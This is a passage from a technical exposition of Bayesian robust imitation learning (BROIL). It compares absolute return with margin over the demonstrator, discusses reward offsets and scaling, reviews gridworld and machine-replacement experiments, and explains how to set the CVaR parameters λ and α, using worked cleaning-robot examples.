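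A second check is to repeat the inference with several values of $\beta$ and compare the resulting policies. Brown and colleagues report very similar results across a range of values, but they also say that their most cautious gridworld policy departs from the demonstration in one state at $\beta = 10$ and matches it everywhere when $\beta$ is large. These reports can both be true if a very small change in the posterior is enough to change a close decision, which is a good reason to compare the agent's actions as well as the weights.

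A natural way to check the sampler is to run several chains from different starting points, choose a policy using the samples from one, and compute its mean and CVaR using the samples from the others. If the CVaR drops sharply, the planner has exploited gaps in the samples it used. Agreement between chains shows only that the sampler worked, because every chain shares the same features, prior and model of the teacher. To find errors in those, it helps to score a few policies whose quality is obvious to a person, including one that does nothing, and check whether the posterior ranks them correctly. This test exposed the problem with the Breakout posterior.

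## Choosing what to measure: absolute return or margin over the demonstrator

BROIL takes the mean and the tail of a performance measure $\psi$, and Brown and colleagues offer two choices for it. One is absolute return, which the cleaning example has used so far:

$$\psi(\pi, R) = \rho(\pi, R).$$

The other is the margin over the demonstrator, which subtracts what the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ earns under the same reward hypothesis:

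$$\psi(\pi, R) = \rho(\pi, R) - \rho(\pi_E, R).$$

The BROIL papers call the margin "baseline regret", although regret usually measures a loss and a higher margin is better. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, had already optimized this quantity for problems with uncertain dynamics. Their policy improves on an existing one where the model is accurate and follows the existing one elsewhere. They proved that the optimization is NP-hard in that setting. BROIL avoids this difficulty because only the reward is uncertain. The demonstrator's return under each reward hypothesis is a fixed number, and subtracting it makes the problem no harder.

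The choice of measure can reverse the robot's decision. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner crosses the patterned patch in her demonstration, and the posterior still gives a 5% probability that the patch is a fragile mosaic. With absolute return and $\alpha = 0.8$, crossing has a CVaR of −5 and the detour has a CVaR of 4, so at $\lambda = 0$ the robot takes the detour. With the margin, crossing always scores zero because the owner crossed too. The detour scores 54 if the patch is a mosaic and −6 if it is harmless. The patch is harmless in all of the detour's worst 20% of cases, so the detour's CVaR is −6 and the robot crosses.

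### Why matching the demonstrator removes risk

With a linear reward, the margin depends only on the difference between two sets of feature counts. Javed and colleagues write it as a sum over features:

$$\rho(\pi, r) - \rho(\pi_E, r) = \sum_j w_j \left(\mu_\pi[j] - \mu_E[j]\right),$$

where $\mu_E$ holds the demonstrator's feature counts. If the policy meets feature $j$ as often as the demonstrator did, the bracket is zero and $w_j$ drops out of the sum, however uncertain it is. Otherwise the uncertainty about $w_j$ enters in proportion to the difference. A policy can therefore lose to the demonstrator by meeting more of a feature that turns out to be bad, or by skipping one that turns out to be good. Under absolute return the term for feature $j$ is $w_j\,\mu_\pi[j]$, so the only way to remove the uncertainty about a feature is to avoid the feature altogether.

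Suppose some policy available to the agent has the demonstrator's feature counts $\mu_E$. That policy's margin is zero under every hypothesis, so its CVaR is also zero. At $\lambda = 0$ BROIL maximises CVaR, so the policy it picks has a CVaR of at least zero. Value at risk is never below CVaR, so the chosen policy matches or beats the demonstrator with posterior probability at least $\alpha$.

For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the guarantee is weaker. Copying still scores zero on the blended objective, so the optimum is at least zero, and because CVaR never exceeds the mean, the expected margin is also at least zero. The CVaR can be negative, but no lower than $-\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the expected margin. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the optimal policy may lose as much in the tail as it gains on average, and at $\lambda = 0.9$, nine times as much.

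*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same argument for agents that learn from a fixed dataset with recorded rewards. The method maximizes a pessimistic estimate of the agent's advantage over the policy that collected the data. This estimate is zero for the data-collecting policy at any degree of pessimism, so with unlimited data the learned policy is never worse than that policy. The proof assumes that the agent can represent the data-collecting policy and that its class of value functions is rich enough. On one task, the method beat the data-collecting policy as the pessimism parameter varied from 0.01 to 10, while pessimism about absolute return worked only for a narrow range of values.

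*MAHALO* (2023), a method for both offline reinforcement learning and imitation, shows the same pattern. Its absolute version has no such guarantee and was more sensitive to hyperparameters. BROIL might similarly be less sensitive to $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ when it uses the margin measure, but Brown and colleagues do not test this.

### When the guarantee fails

An agent rarely has the demonstrator's policy, only recordings, so Brown and colleagues estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging the discounted feature sums over them. Suppose the estimate is off by a vector $e$. A policy that copies the demonstrator exactly then has an apparent margin of $-w \cdot e$, which varies with the reward hypothesis $w$. If $w$ has unit L2 norm, this error is at most $\lVert e \rVert$ in size, so the best apparent CVaR can fall to $-\lVert e \rVert$. The chosen policy's real CVaR can fall to $-2\lVert e \rVert$, because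 the same error also distorts that policy's own margin.

More recordings reduce the random part of this error. For a closely related method that learns from preferences, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that estimating the reference from $N$ sampled trajectories adds a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ to the error bound, so halving that term takes four times as many trajectories.

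Truncated recordings cause an error that more recordings of the same length won't fix. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a feature that the demonstrator meets on every step has a discounted count of 20 over an unlimited horizon, but only 12.8 in a recording that stops after 20 steps. If the feature's weight is −1, the demonstrator appears to have lost 12.8 instead of 20. A policy that copies the demonstrator exactly then seems to fall short by 7.2, and there may be no policy with a margin of zero. If the weight is 1, the same policy seems to gain 7.2. This is arguably worse, because a policy can lose up to 7.2 through risky behaviour and still appear to match the demonstrator.

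Where the demonstrations start also matters, because the policy's feature counts are an average over the task's starting states. If every demonstration begins next to the exit, the demonstrator looks unrealistically efficient. A person may also use information or physical abilities that the robot lacks, so the robot might be unable to match the person's feature counts even when they are estimated perfectly.

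A wrong posterior undermines the guarantee differently. Suppose the owner takes the detour and the posterior leaves out the mosaic. Crossing then has a margin of 6 under every listed hypothesis, so the robot crosses with an apparent CVaR of 6. If the pattern is a mosaic, the robot does 54 worse than its owner. Copying her would have given a margin of zero under any reward, listed or not. The posterior matters only when the robot departs from her behaviour, which it must do to improve on her.

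Copying the demonstrator also requires features that represent everything that matters. A policy with the demonstrator's feature counts earns the demonstrator's return under any reward that is linear in those features. But if the owner avoids a sleeping cat and no feature represents the cat, a policy can match every count and still run into the cat.

### Between imitation and return-seeking

If the objective measures the margin over the demonstrator, lowering $\lambda$ makes the policy treat features with uncertain weights more as the demonstrator does, while it still improves on the demonstrator where the weights are known. If the objective measures absolute return, lowering $\lambda$ makes the policy more cautious, which may or may not resemble imitation. At $\lambda = 1$, both measures give the same policy.

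A second cleaning problem shows all three cases. Dirt has a known weight of 1. The pattern is equally likely to have a weight of −3, if it is delicate, or +3, if it is a doormat that needs cleaning. The owner's route has feature counts of 6 for dirt and 2 for the pattern. The robot can copy that route, choose one of three alternatives, or randomize among the four. Because the two hypotheses are equally likely, the tail at any $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more contains only the worse one.

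| Route | Dirt, pattern | Return at −3 | Return at +3 | Margin at −3 | Margin at +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the owner | 6, 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Same pattern, more dirt | 9, 2 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Avoid the pattern | 7, 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | −5 |
| Cover more of the pattern | 10, 4 | −2 | 22 | −2 | 10 |

At $\lambda = 0$ with absolute return, the robot avoids the pattern because doing so gives the highest worst-case return, 7. It therefore doesn't imitate the owner, who spent time on the pattern. With the margin over the owner, avoiding the pattern is risky because the robot's return could be 5 below hers. The robot instead takes the second route, which matches her exposure to the pattern and collects three more units of dirt. The extra dirt is a gain under both hypotheses, so the robot chooses this route even at the most cautious setting.

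Raising $\lambda$ makes the robot accept more risk under either measure. With absolute return, it switches from avoiding the pattern to taking the second route at $\lambda = 2/3$, then to covering more of the pattern at $\lambda = 5/6$. With the margin, it takes the second route until $\lambda = 5/6$ and then makes the same final switch.

The two agree at $\lambda = 1$ because

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho(\pi, R) - \rho(\pi_E, R)] = \mathbb{E}[\rho(\pi, R)] - \mathbb{E}[\rho(\pi_E, R)],$$

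and the last term does not depend on the robot's policy. Subtracting it lowers every policy's score by the same amount. In the CVaR the subtraction has an effect only because the demonstrator's return differs between hypotheses, which changes the hypotheses that form the tail.

Javed and colleagues make a similar point about poor demonstrations. If preferences over suboptimal trajectories make the agent confident that certain states are good or bad, a low-risk policy visits the good states more often and the bad states less often than the demonstrator did. It imitates the demonstrator only to hedge against reward weights that remain uncertain.

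The preference for matching the demonstrator reflects a decision that doing worse than the demonstrator is the loss to guard against. It adds no evidence about the reward, because the posterior already takes the demonstration into account. Brown and colleagues cite reinforcement learning work that found a relative objective more appropriate when a good baseline policy is available. If the demonstrator is careless, a margin of zero is a low standard, and a robot that copies her exposure to a hazard may do real damage while still meeting it. Brown and colleagues use absolute return for their factory problem because it has no demonstrator to compare against.

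### Offsets: where each hypothesis puts zero

Measuring absolute return means comparing totals from different reward functions, and those totals may not share a meaningful zero. In the example above, suppose a constant is subtracted from every step's reward under the +3 hypothesis, so that each route's return falls by 30 over a fixed horizon. The four returns in that column become −18, −15, −23 and −8. Preferences between routes stay the same under either hypothesis, because all four returns fell by the same amount.

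At $\lambda = 0$, the absolute-return robot nevertheless switches from avoiding the pattern to spending as much time on it as it can. Every route now does worst under +3, so the tail consists of +3 alone, and covering more of the pattern gives the highest return there, −8. All the margins stay the same, because the owner's return also fell by 30.

Demonstrations can't determine the constant term in the reward. In a task with a fixed or unlimited horizon, adding a constant to every reward changes the value of all actions in a state by the same amount, which cancels in the Boltzmann likelihood. The constant also cancels in the Bradley–Terry model when the two trajectories have the same length. A reward hypothesis and its shifted copy therefore fit the data equally well, and any difference in their posterior probability comes from the prior or the feature encoding.

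*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* keeps every reward function that explains the preferences almost as well as the best one, then maximizes the policy's worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of trajectories. It subtracts the reference's reward because preferences limit the uncertainty about the difference between two trajectories' rewards, but not about the reward of a single trajectory. If the true reward is among the candidates and the reference is one of the distributions that produced the data, the learned policy is, with high probability, at least as good as the reference under the true reward.

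Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered the problem in inverse reward design. They proved that their posterior does not change if someone adds a constant vector to all the features, but their worst-case planner's choice can. Take two actions, and shift the features so that the second action's are all zero. The second action then has a reward of zero under every hypothesis, and the planner chooses it unless the first action is better under all of them. Shifting the features to put the first action at zero reverses the default. They conclude that "Rewards need a reference point", and they compare three:

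- The initial state. Fixing its value at zero under every hypothesis makes the robot tend to stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain.
- The feature counts from the training environment. With these at zero, the robot tries to reproduce the behaviour that the designer's written reward produced there.
- A normalizing constant computed over all trajectories, $\log \int e^{w \cdot \phi(\xi)}\, d\xi$, where $\phi(\xi)$ is the feature total of trajectory $\xi$. Subtracting it roughly controls for how much reward is available in the environment under each hypothesis.

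In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' lava gridworlds, the training feature counts worked best as the reference. Measuring reward relative to them is essentially measuring the margin over the demonstrator, with behaviour produced by the written reward in place of a demonstration. They attribute this result to the similarity between their training and test environments, which usually let the robot find a path much like one from training. They expect the right reference to depend on the situation. For example, a robot might do better to stay put if all its training routes are blocked.

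The cancellation also depends on the horizon. If an episode can end early, a constant $c$ per step adds $c$ times the difference in episode length to the undiscounted margin. A penalty of 1 per step adds 3 to the margin of a policy that exits three steps before the demonstrator. The penalty is therefore part of the task, and subtracting a reference should not remove it.

### Scale: how much each hypothesis counts

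The margin still depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in a hypothesis by 10 multiplies both its returns and its margins by 10. The hypothesis then has more influence on the mean and, if it is in the tail, on the CVaR. Rescaling can therefore change the chosen policy even at $\lambda = 1$.

The usual remedy is to give every weight vector the same norm, but this can make a large loss look small. In the original cleaning problem, the weights for dirt and pattern are (1, 0) if the pattern is harmless and (1, −15) if it is a fragile mosaic. The second vector has an L2 norm of about 15. Rescaling both to unit norm therefore changes the return from crossing a mosaic from −50 to −3.3, while the return from crossing a harmless pattern remains 10. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the CVaR of crossing rises from −5 to 6.7 and the CVaR of the detour falls from 4 to 3.1, so even at the most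 cautious setting the robot now crosses the pattern, even if it is a mosaic. If the owner took the detour, using the margin also favors crossing, which has a CVaR of 3.6, over copying her, which has a CVaR of zero.

Normalization amounts to assuming that the stakes are similar under every hypothesis. One can instead fix the weight of one well-understood feature, as the original example does by valuing a unit of dirt at 1 whatever the pattern is. Every other weight is then measured in units of dirt, and a very harmful mistake still counts as very harmful. This requires a feature whose sign and importance are not in doubt, and a person still has to judge how large the other weights could plausibly be.

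### The gridworld experiment

Brown and colleagues compared the two measures in a small gridworld with red and white cells whose rewards are unknown and a discount factor of 0.95. The agent moves in the four cardinal directions, its moves always succeed, and the episode ends in the bottom-right corner. A single demonstration reaches the exit over white cells, which suggests that red is worse than white and that leaving is good. It doesn't show how bad red is or what to do in the top-right states, where the shortest way out passes through red.

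Brown and colleagues used Bayesian IRL to draw 2,000 reward functions from this demonstration, and set $\alpha = 0.95$. They also published a notebook that reproduces the experiment.

When the policy is optimized for its margin over the demonstrator and $\lambda = 0$, it avoids red cells completely. The demonstrator never entered a red cell, so a policy that enters one could earn less than the demonstrator under any hypothesis that heavily penalizes red. As $\lambda$ rises, the policy takes more shortcuts, and at $\lambda = 1$ it cuts through the red cells. With absolute return, even the $\lambda = 0$ policy takes a shortcut through the red cell on the far right.

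The most cautious setting can still favor crossing a red cell, because white cells carry penalties too. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that an agent in the top right can leave by crossing seven white cells or by crossing two white cells and one red. Under one hypothesis, the penalty is 0.70 for a white cell and 0.71 for a red one, so the total is 4.9 for the long way and 2.1 for the shortcut. Under another, the penalties are 0.10 and 0.995, so the totals are 0.7 and 1.2. The shortcut's largest total penalty is 2.1, compared with 4.9 for the long way, so a planner that guards against low absolute returns takes the shortcut.

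Now suppose that the demonstrator, starting elsewhere, also crossed seven white cells. The long way then has a margin of zero under both hypotheses, while the shortcut has a margin of 2.8 under the first and −0.5 under the second. A planner that guards against falling behind the demonstrator takes the long way. The high penalty for white cells is no longer a risk, because the demonstrator incurred it too.

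The absolute-return policy is also the one that departs from the demonstration in a single state. Brown and colleagues attribute this departure to the inverse temperature $\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, an action whose value is 0.1 below the best is still 37% as likely as the best one, so the posterior retains hypotheses under which the demonstrator made a small mistake. The robot also plans for those hypotheses, which leads it to prefer a different action in this state. With a large $\beta$, their probability becomes negligible and the departure disappears.

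The risk-neutral baseline was Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy IRL. It fits a single reward under which a trajectory's probability is proportional to $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$ and the expected feature counts match the demonstration. Brown and colleagues used the same $\beta$ and weight normalization as for Bayesian IRL and chose the remaining settings by trying several values. The resulting policy was highly random, sometimes taking shortcuts through red and sometimes moving away from the exit. Planning optimally for the fitted reward would have removed this randomness. Because the randomness probably accounts for some of the policy's poor performance, the comparison does not isolate the effect of ignoring risk.

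The risk-averse baseline was LPAL, the linear-programming method of Syed, Bowling and Schapire, which maximizes the worst-case margin over the expert. The original assumes that the designer knows which features are good and which are bad. Brown and colleagues dropped that assumption and allowed any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The worst-case margin then simplifies to

$$\min_{\lVert w \rVert_1 \le 1} w \cdot (\mu_\pi - \hat\mu_E) = -\max_j \left|\mu_\pi[j] - \hat\mu_E[j]\right|,$$

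where $\hat\mu_E$ is the estimate of the demonstrator's feature counts. The right-hand side is never positive, so this version of LPAL can't do better than match the demonstrator's counts. Meeting fewer white cells than the demonstrator counts against a policy as much as meeting more. In the gridworld, LPAL avoided red but chose a highly random policy that did not always leave quickly. The original version, if told that both features are costs, would not have penalized a policy for crossing fewer white cells. The modification therefore removed much of the advantage that LPAL could have had over plain imitation.

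Brown and colleagues evaluated every policy under all 2,000 sampled rewards and sorted the results from worst to best. The absolute-return policy had the flattest distribution of returns. The margin policy's returns followed the demonstrator's more closely, and it had the better tail when they measured performance relative to the demonstrator. Both policies did substantially better than the two baselines. When they compared policies by margin, BROIL also dominated the baselines on both expected margin and CVaR.

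Part of this result is guaranteed mathematically, because an exact solver that maximizes CVaR over a set of samples finds a policy whose CVaR on those samples is at least as high as any other policy's, and the baselines optimize different objectives. The experiment also shows that the gap can be large and that the two measures lead to visibly different behaviour at the same $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. Brown and colleagues deliberately did not commit to a true reward function, so the experiment can't show which measure would serve a real demonstrator better.

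## Setting the risk parameters λ and α

After choosing a performance measure, the user must set α and λ. The tail level α determines how much of the bad tail CVaR averages over, and λ determines how much weight the overall mean gets relative to that tail average. Their effects overlap, and neither has a simple relationship to caution.

### What each parameter does

At α = 0 the tail is the whole distribution, so CVaR equals the mean and λ has no effect. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory*, a 2015 thesis, uses this case to define a risk-neutral player. As α rises, the tail shrinks towards the worst hypotheses, until it contains only the worst one. This happens once the worst hypothesis has a probability of at least 1 − α (Street, 2009, *On the Conditional Value-at-Risk Probability-dependent Utility Function*). Maximizing CVaR is then the same as worst-case planning, and raising α further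 changes nothing.

The cleaning robot example shows how α and λ interact. If the pattern has a 5% chance of being a fragile mosaic, crossing it has a mean return of 7 and a CVaR of 10 − 3/(1 − α) for any α up to 0.95. The detour has a return of 4 whether or not the pattern is a mosaic.

| α | CVaR of crossing | The robot crosses when |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | always |
| 0.5 | 4 | λ is above 0 |
| 0.8 | −5 | λ is above 0.75 |
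| 0.9 | −20 | λ is above 0.89 |
| 0.95 or more | −50 | λ is above 0.95 |

A robot with λ = 0.8 therefore crosses at α = 0.8 and takes the detour at α = 0.9. λ is a poor measure of how cautious an agent is unless α is also given.

Together, λ and α determine how much the objective falls when a policy's return drops by one unit under a hypothesis with probability $p$. The objective falls by $\lambda p$ outside the tail and by $p$ times $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/(1-\alpha)$ inside it, the same factor that limits the protection against underestimated probabilities. With λ = 0.5, a unit lost in the tail counts 21 times as much as a unit lost elsewhere at α = 0.95, and 101 times as much at α = 0.99. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (2009) derives a utility function with the same kind of kink and interprets the steeper slope as loss aversion, Kahneman and Tversky's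 term for people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains. Here, however, the kink is at the value at risk, so the "losses" are shortfalls below a threshold that moves with the policy.

A high λ with a high α differs somewhat from a low λ with a moderate α. At λ = 0, the objective depends only on returns in the tail. A policy that returns 4.01 under every hypothesis therefore ranks above one that returns 4 in the worst 5% of cases and 100 in the rest, but even a small positive λ reverses that ranking.

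Papers differ on whether a higher λ or α means more or less risk aversion, so it helps to check the definitions before borrowing settings. In *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021), α is the size of the tail, so a smaller α means more risk aversion. In *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019), λ multiplies the CVaR instead of the mean.

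### A two-action example

Suppose two reward hypotheses are equally likely and the agent has two actions. Action A returns 10 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, while action B returns 0 and 8. Let α = 0.9. Each hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, which is more than the 10% in the tail, so CVaR is the lower of the returns under the two hypotheses.

An agent that chooses A with probability $q$ has an expected return of $10q$ under the first hypothesis and $8(1-q)$ under the second. The mean of these two returns is $4 + q$. Both returns are 4.44 at $q = 4/9$.

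Below 4/9, raising $q$ raises both the mean and the lower return, so the agent should always go at least that far. Above 4/9 the second hypothesis is the worse one, and the objective is

$$\lambda(4+q) + (1-\lambda)\,8(1-q).$$

Its slope in $q$ is $9\lambda - 8$. For every λ below 8/9 the slope is negative and the optimum stays at $q = 4/9$. For every λ above 8/9 the slope is positive and the optimum is $q = 1$, which means always choosing A, with a mean of 5 and a CVaR of zero.

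So the best policy can be a random mix of actions. Each action alone has a CVaR of zero, but mixing them raises it to 4.44 because they fail under different hypotheses. In the cleaning problem, the detour returns 4 whatever the pattern is, so the only gain from sometimes crossing is a higher mean, and the optimum is one route or the other.

The value of 4.44 is an expected return, and on any single run the agent still gets 10, 8 or nothing. The random policy gets nothing with probability 5/9 under the first hypothesis and 4/9 under the second, which averages to one half. Always choosing A also gets nothing half the time. The hedge works if the agent acts many times under the same unknown reward, because the returns then average out. If the agent acts once and the main concern is to avoid getting nothing, the random policy is no safer than always choosing A. BROIL treats both cases the same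 because it averages over the agent's own randomness before it measures tail risk.

The example also suggests that λ is hard to tune. The behaviour stays the same as λ rises from 0 to 0.88, then changes completely by 0.90. Someone who tried only λ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 might conclude that the method isn't sensitive to risk.

Policies in between can also be efficient. Choosing A with probability 0.7 gives a mean of 4.7 and a CVaR of 2.4, and no policy improves one without lowering the other. But this policy lies on a straight stretch of the efficient frontier, so it is optimal only at λ = 8/9, where it ties with every other policy on the stretch. In general, varying λ can reliably find only the corners of the frontier.

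With just two equally likely hypotheses, α and λ are interchangeable. Setting λ = 8/9 and α = 0.9 gives the worse hypothesis a total weight of 5/9, and so does setting λ = 0 and α = 0.1.

### The machine-replacement experiment

Brown and colleagues traced a full frontier for the factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. The problem has four states, which represent stages of the machine's aging, and in each state the factory can replace the parts or do nothing. The machine is equally likely to start in any state, and the discount factor is 0.95. They used the hand-set priors described earlier, with a gamma-distributed cost for doing nothing, and sampled 2,000 reward functions. They computed the optimal policy for a range of λ with α = 0.99.

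At λ = 1 the policy never replaces parts, because doing nothing costs less on average in every state. As λ falls, it sometimes replaces them. At λ = 0 it replaces parts with some probability in the second and third states and always in the fourth, where the machine is oldest and neglect could be most expensive.

The randomness is a hedge, as in the two-action example. If neglect in the third state is ruinous, a policy that replaces parts half the time there takes roughly half the damage. The factory has many machines, so it can easily carry out this policy by servicing half of those in the third state.

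Brown and colleagues report that giving up a small amount of expected return greatly improved CVaR, and that every policy with λ below 1 had a much smaller tail than the risk-neutral one. In general, the efficient frontier bends outward because the planner can randomize between two policies. The first units of expected return given up from the risk-neutral policy therefore improve CVaR at least as much as later ones, but the size of that initial improvement depends on the problem. Gamma-distributed costs, with low means and long tails, are close to ideal for a method like this, and a prior with thin tails would have left much less to gain. Brown and colleagues published scripts for the frontier, the action probabilities and the return distributions, so readers can test other priors.

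### Setting α and filling the tail

Common values of α are 0.9 to 0.99, and *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* also lists 0.999 as typical. The probability of the outcomes that matter is a better starting point than custom. If the worry is a group of hypotheses with a combined probability of about 5%, α = 0.95 makes the tail about that size. At α = 0.8, the same hypotheses make up only a quarter of the tail average and are diluted by harmless cases. With α well above 0.95, the tail average includes only the most extreme members of the group.

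Any change in α can change the optimal decision. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* gives an example in which a controller picks a number $u$ to minimize the cost $u^2 + (w+u)^2$, where $w$ is a random disturbance with mean zero. The choice $u = 0$ minimizes the average cost for any such disturbance. For CVaR with a skewed disturbance, any $u$ that is optimal at one tail level is suboptimal at all the others. It is therefore worth solving for two or three values of α to check whether the policy changes in a way that matters.

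After choosing α, the user should count the sampled hypotheses in the tail. If all $N$ hypotheses are equally likely, the tail holds $N(1-\alpha)$ of them. This number is often very small in published experiments.

| Experiment | Hypotheses | α | Contents of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 7, equally likely | 0.95 | Worst hypothesis only |
| Crossing uncertain terrain | 5, the worst at 5% | 0.96 | Worst hypothesis only |
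| Robot arm, hand-written prior | 3, the worst at 10% | 0.9 | Worst hypothesis only |
| Collecting trash | 20 samples | 0.95 | 1 sample |
| Robot arm and Atari Boxing, learned posterior | 20 samples | 0.9 | 2 samples |
| Machine replacement | 2,000 samples | 0.99 | 20 samples |
| Gridworld | 2,000 samples | 0.95 | 100 samples |

The last two rows come from Brown and colleagues and the others from Javed and colleagues. In four of Javed and colleagues' settings, the objective blends the mean with the worst hypothesis on the list. That may be a sensible objective, but we can learn little about tail averages from those experiments. For the cart, any α above 6/7 would have given the same results.

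The number of tail samples needed depends on how spread out the tail is. If the shortfalls below the value at risk follow an exponential distribution with average $s$, then for a fixed policy and $k$ independent samples in the tail, the standard error of the estimated CVaR is about $1.4\,s/\sqrt{k}$. The error is about 0.3 times the average shortfall with 20 tail samples and 0.14 times with 100. Keeping 100 samples in the tail takes 2,000 samples in total at α = 0.95, 10,000 at α = 0.99 and 100,000 at α = 0.999. Successive MCMC samples resemble each other, so MCMC needs more than this. If planning with that many hypotheses takes too much computation, lowering α is more honest than keeping α = 0.99 and averaging over a handful of samples.

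### Choosing a point on the frontier

Because λ selects corners, an evenly spaced grid of values tends to return the same few policies repeatedly. A more efficient search starts by solving near λ = 0 and near λ = 1. If the two policies differ in mean by $\Delta m$ and in CVaR by $\Delta c$, they tie at

$$\lambda = \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta m + \Delta c}.$$

Solving at that λ either finds a better policy, which splits the interval in two, or shows that the frontier has no corner between the two policies. In the two-action example, $\Delta m$ is 0.56 and $\Delta c$ is 4.44, so the policies tie at λ = 8/9, and three solves map the whole frontier. It is better to start slightly above λ = 0, because at zero all policies with the same CVaR score equally and the planner may return one with a needlessly low mean. Gradient-based training can also become unstable at λ = 0.

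The weight λ sets the exchange rate between expected return and CVaR. A planner will give up at most $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ units of CVaR to gain one unit of expected return. This limit is one unit at λ = 0.5 and nine units at λ = 0.9.

*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization for Long-Term Contract vs. Spot Allocation Decisions* (Papageorgiou, 2025) uses a similar ratio for an electricity producer that divides its output between fixed-price contracts and a volatile spot market. The ratio is the gain in expected profit divided by the drop in tail profit, both measured against a risk-free plan that sells nothing on the spot market. In the two-action example, moving from the hedge to always choosing A has a ratio of 0.125. Most people could say whether they would accept a trade described this way.

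Many people will find it easier still to name a loss they can tolerate. The planner then maximizes the mean subject to a floor on CVaR, and nobody has to choose λ. With a floor of 2.4 in the two-action example, the planner chooses A with probability 0.7, the policy that no sweep over λ would single out. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* has a portfolio example with the same property. A looser loss limit changes how much of the portfolio the investor puts at risk, but every limit implies the same penalty, so specifying the penalty would not determine the limit.

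The floor needs a meaningful zero, which is another reason to use the margin over the demonstrator when there is one. An owner can judge a floor such as "on average across the worst 5% of cases, at most 3 units worse than the owner", whereas a floor on absolute return depends on any arbitrary constants in the reward hypotheses. Because CVaR is an average, a policy can meet a floor of −3 and still score −60 under a single hypothesis if the rest of the tail is mild. Before settling on a policy, it helps to look at the few hypotheses under which it does worst and what it would do there.

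### Why the optimized value is too high

A planner's estimates of the mean and CVaR of its own policy are optimistic. Even for a fixed policy, the CVaR of a finite sample is too high on average, because the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula picks the threshold that gives the highest value on those samples. The planner also uses the same samples to choose its policy, which favours policies whose values those samples overestimate.

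The cleaning robot shows how large the effect can be. Let α = 0.95 and λ = 0, and suppose the robot plans with 20 independent samples. The true CVaR of crossing is −50, because mosaics make up exactly the worst 5%. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 samples includes a mosaic, in which case the robot crosses and reports a CVaR of 10. Otherwise it takes the detour and reports 4. Its reported CVaR averages 6.2, although no policy has a true CVaR above 4. The true CVaR of the policies it chooses averages −15.4.

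More samples reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. With 2,000 samples, the sampled CVaR of crossing averages about −47.7 instead of −50, and this error is no longer large enough to change the decision. Brown and colleagues note that their objective is a sample average approximation, a standard technique with known finite-sample properties, but they do not mention testing their machine-replacement policies on fresh samples.

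Scoring the finished policies on posterior samples that the planner did not use removes this optimism. The comparison between chains described earlier does this, and its estimates are the ones that should be plotted on the frontier. Scoring a policy takes much less computation than planning, so the planner can use 2,000 samples and the check can use 100,000. If the user then picks the frontier policy that scores best on the held-out samples, its score will again tend to be optimistic, but much less so because there are only a few policies to choose from.

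### Where would λ come from?

One objection is that nobody knows their own λ. *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (2016) describes the choice of a risk function in practice as "mostly ad hoc", with very little reference to decision makers' preferences. Experiments don't solve this problem. Javed and colleagues report some results for whichever λ performed best, but a user who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ that way.

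The best approach is to ask people about outcomes instead of parameters. *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* credits Delage and Li (2016) with the first method for doing so. The decision maker compares pairs of risky losses, and the method plans with the most pessimistic risk measure consistent with these comparisons.

A simple version works for BROIL with α fixed. The designer can ask the robot's owner whether it should cross a pattern that has a 5% chance of being a mosaic with weight −15. At α = 0.8, a "no" means her λ is at most 0.75. The designer can then ask about a less valuable mosaic with weight −8. Crossing that one has a mean of 8.4 and a CVaR of 2, so a "yes" means her λ is at least 0.31. Together, the answers put λ between 0.31 and 0.75, and a cautious planner would use the lower end. Her answers may be inconsistent or may not fit any mixture of mean and CVaR, which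 would be worth finding out before deployment.

### Is CVaR the right measure?

One NeurIPS reviewer of Brown and colleagues' paper was not convinced that CVaR is the best way to adjust risk sensitivity, but agreed that it is fairly natural and has support in the literature. The doubt is reasonable, because there are many alternatives. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) describes a family of risk measures, each defined by a penalty function that the user picks in advance. The family includes CVaR, the mean adjusted for variance, and a smoothed CVaR, which replaces the sharp corner at the threshold with a curve and adds a temperature parameter to set.

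Variance is the familiar measure of risk, but it penalizes returns above the mean as well as those below it. Compare a policy that always returns 4 with one that returns 4 or 100 with equal probability. The second is never worse, but its variance is 2,304, so a planner that subtracts 0.03 times the variance from the mean scores it at −17 and picks the first. CVaR can't rank the second policy lower. Street lists monotonicity among CVaR's properties, which means that if one policy does at least as well as another in every case, its CVaR is at least as high.

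CVaR also has practical advantages. Rockafellar and Uryasev's follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, stresses that CVaR suits finite lists of scenarios and can be optimized by linear programming. CVaR's parameter α is a probability, so α = 0.95 means the same thing whether returns are in single digits or thousands. Brown and colleagues note that their approach extends to other convex risk measures, such as entropic risk, with which Javed and colleagues got similar results. CVaR's protection against underestimated probabilities, described earlier, also partly addresses misspecification, which the same reviewer considered the most important issue.

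CVaR has a weakness that these replies do not address. Street shows that it is not a classical expected utility, because the threshold below which outcomes get extra weight depends on the whole distribution. Outcomes that are irrelevant to a decision can therefore change it.

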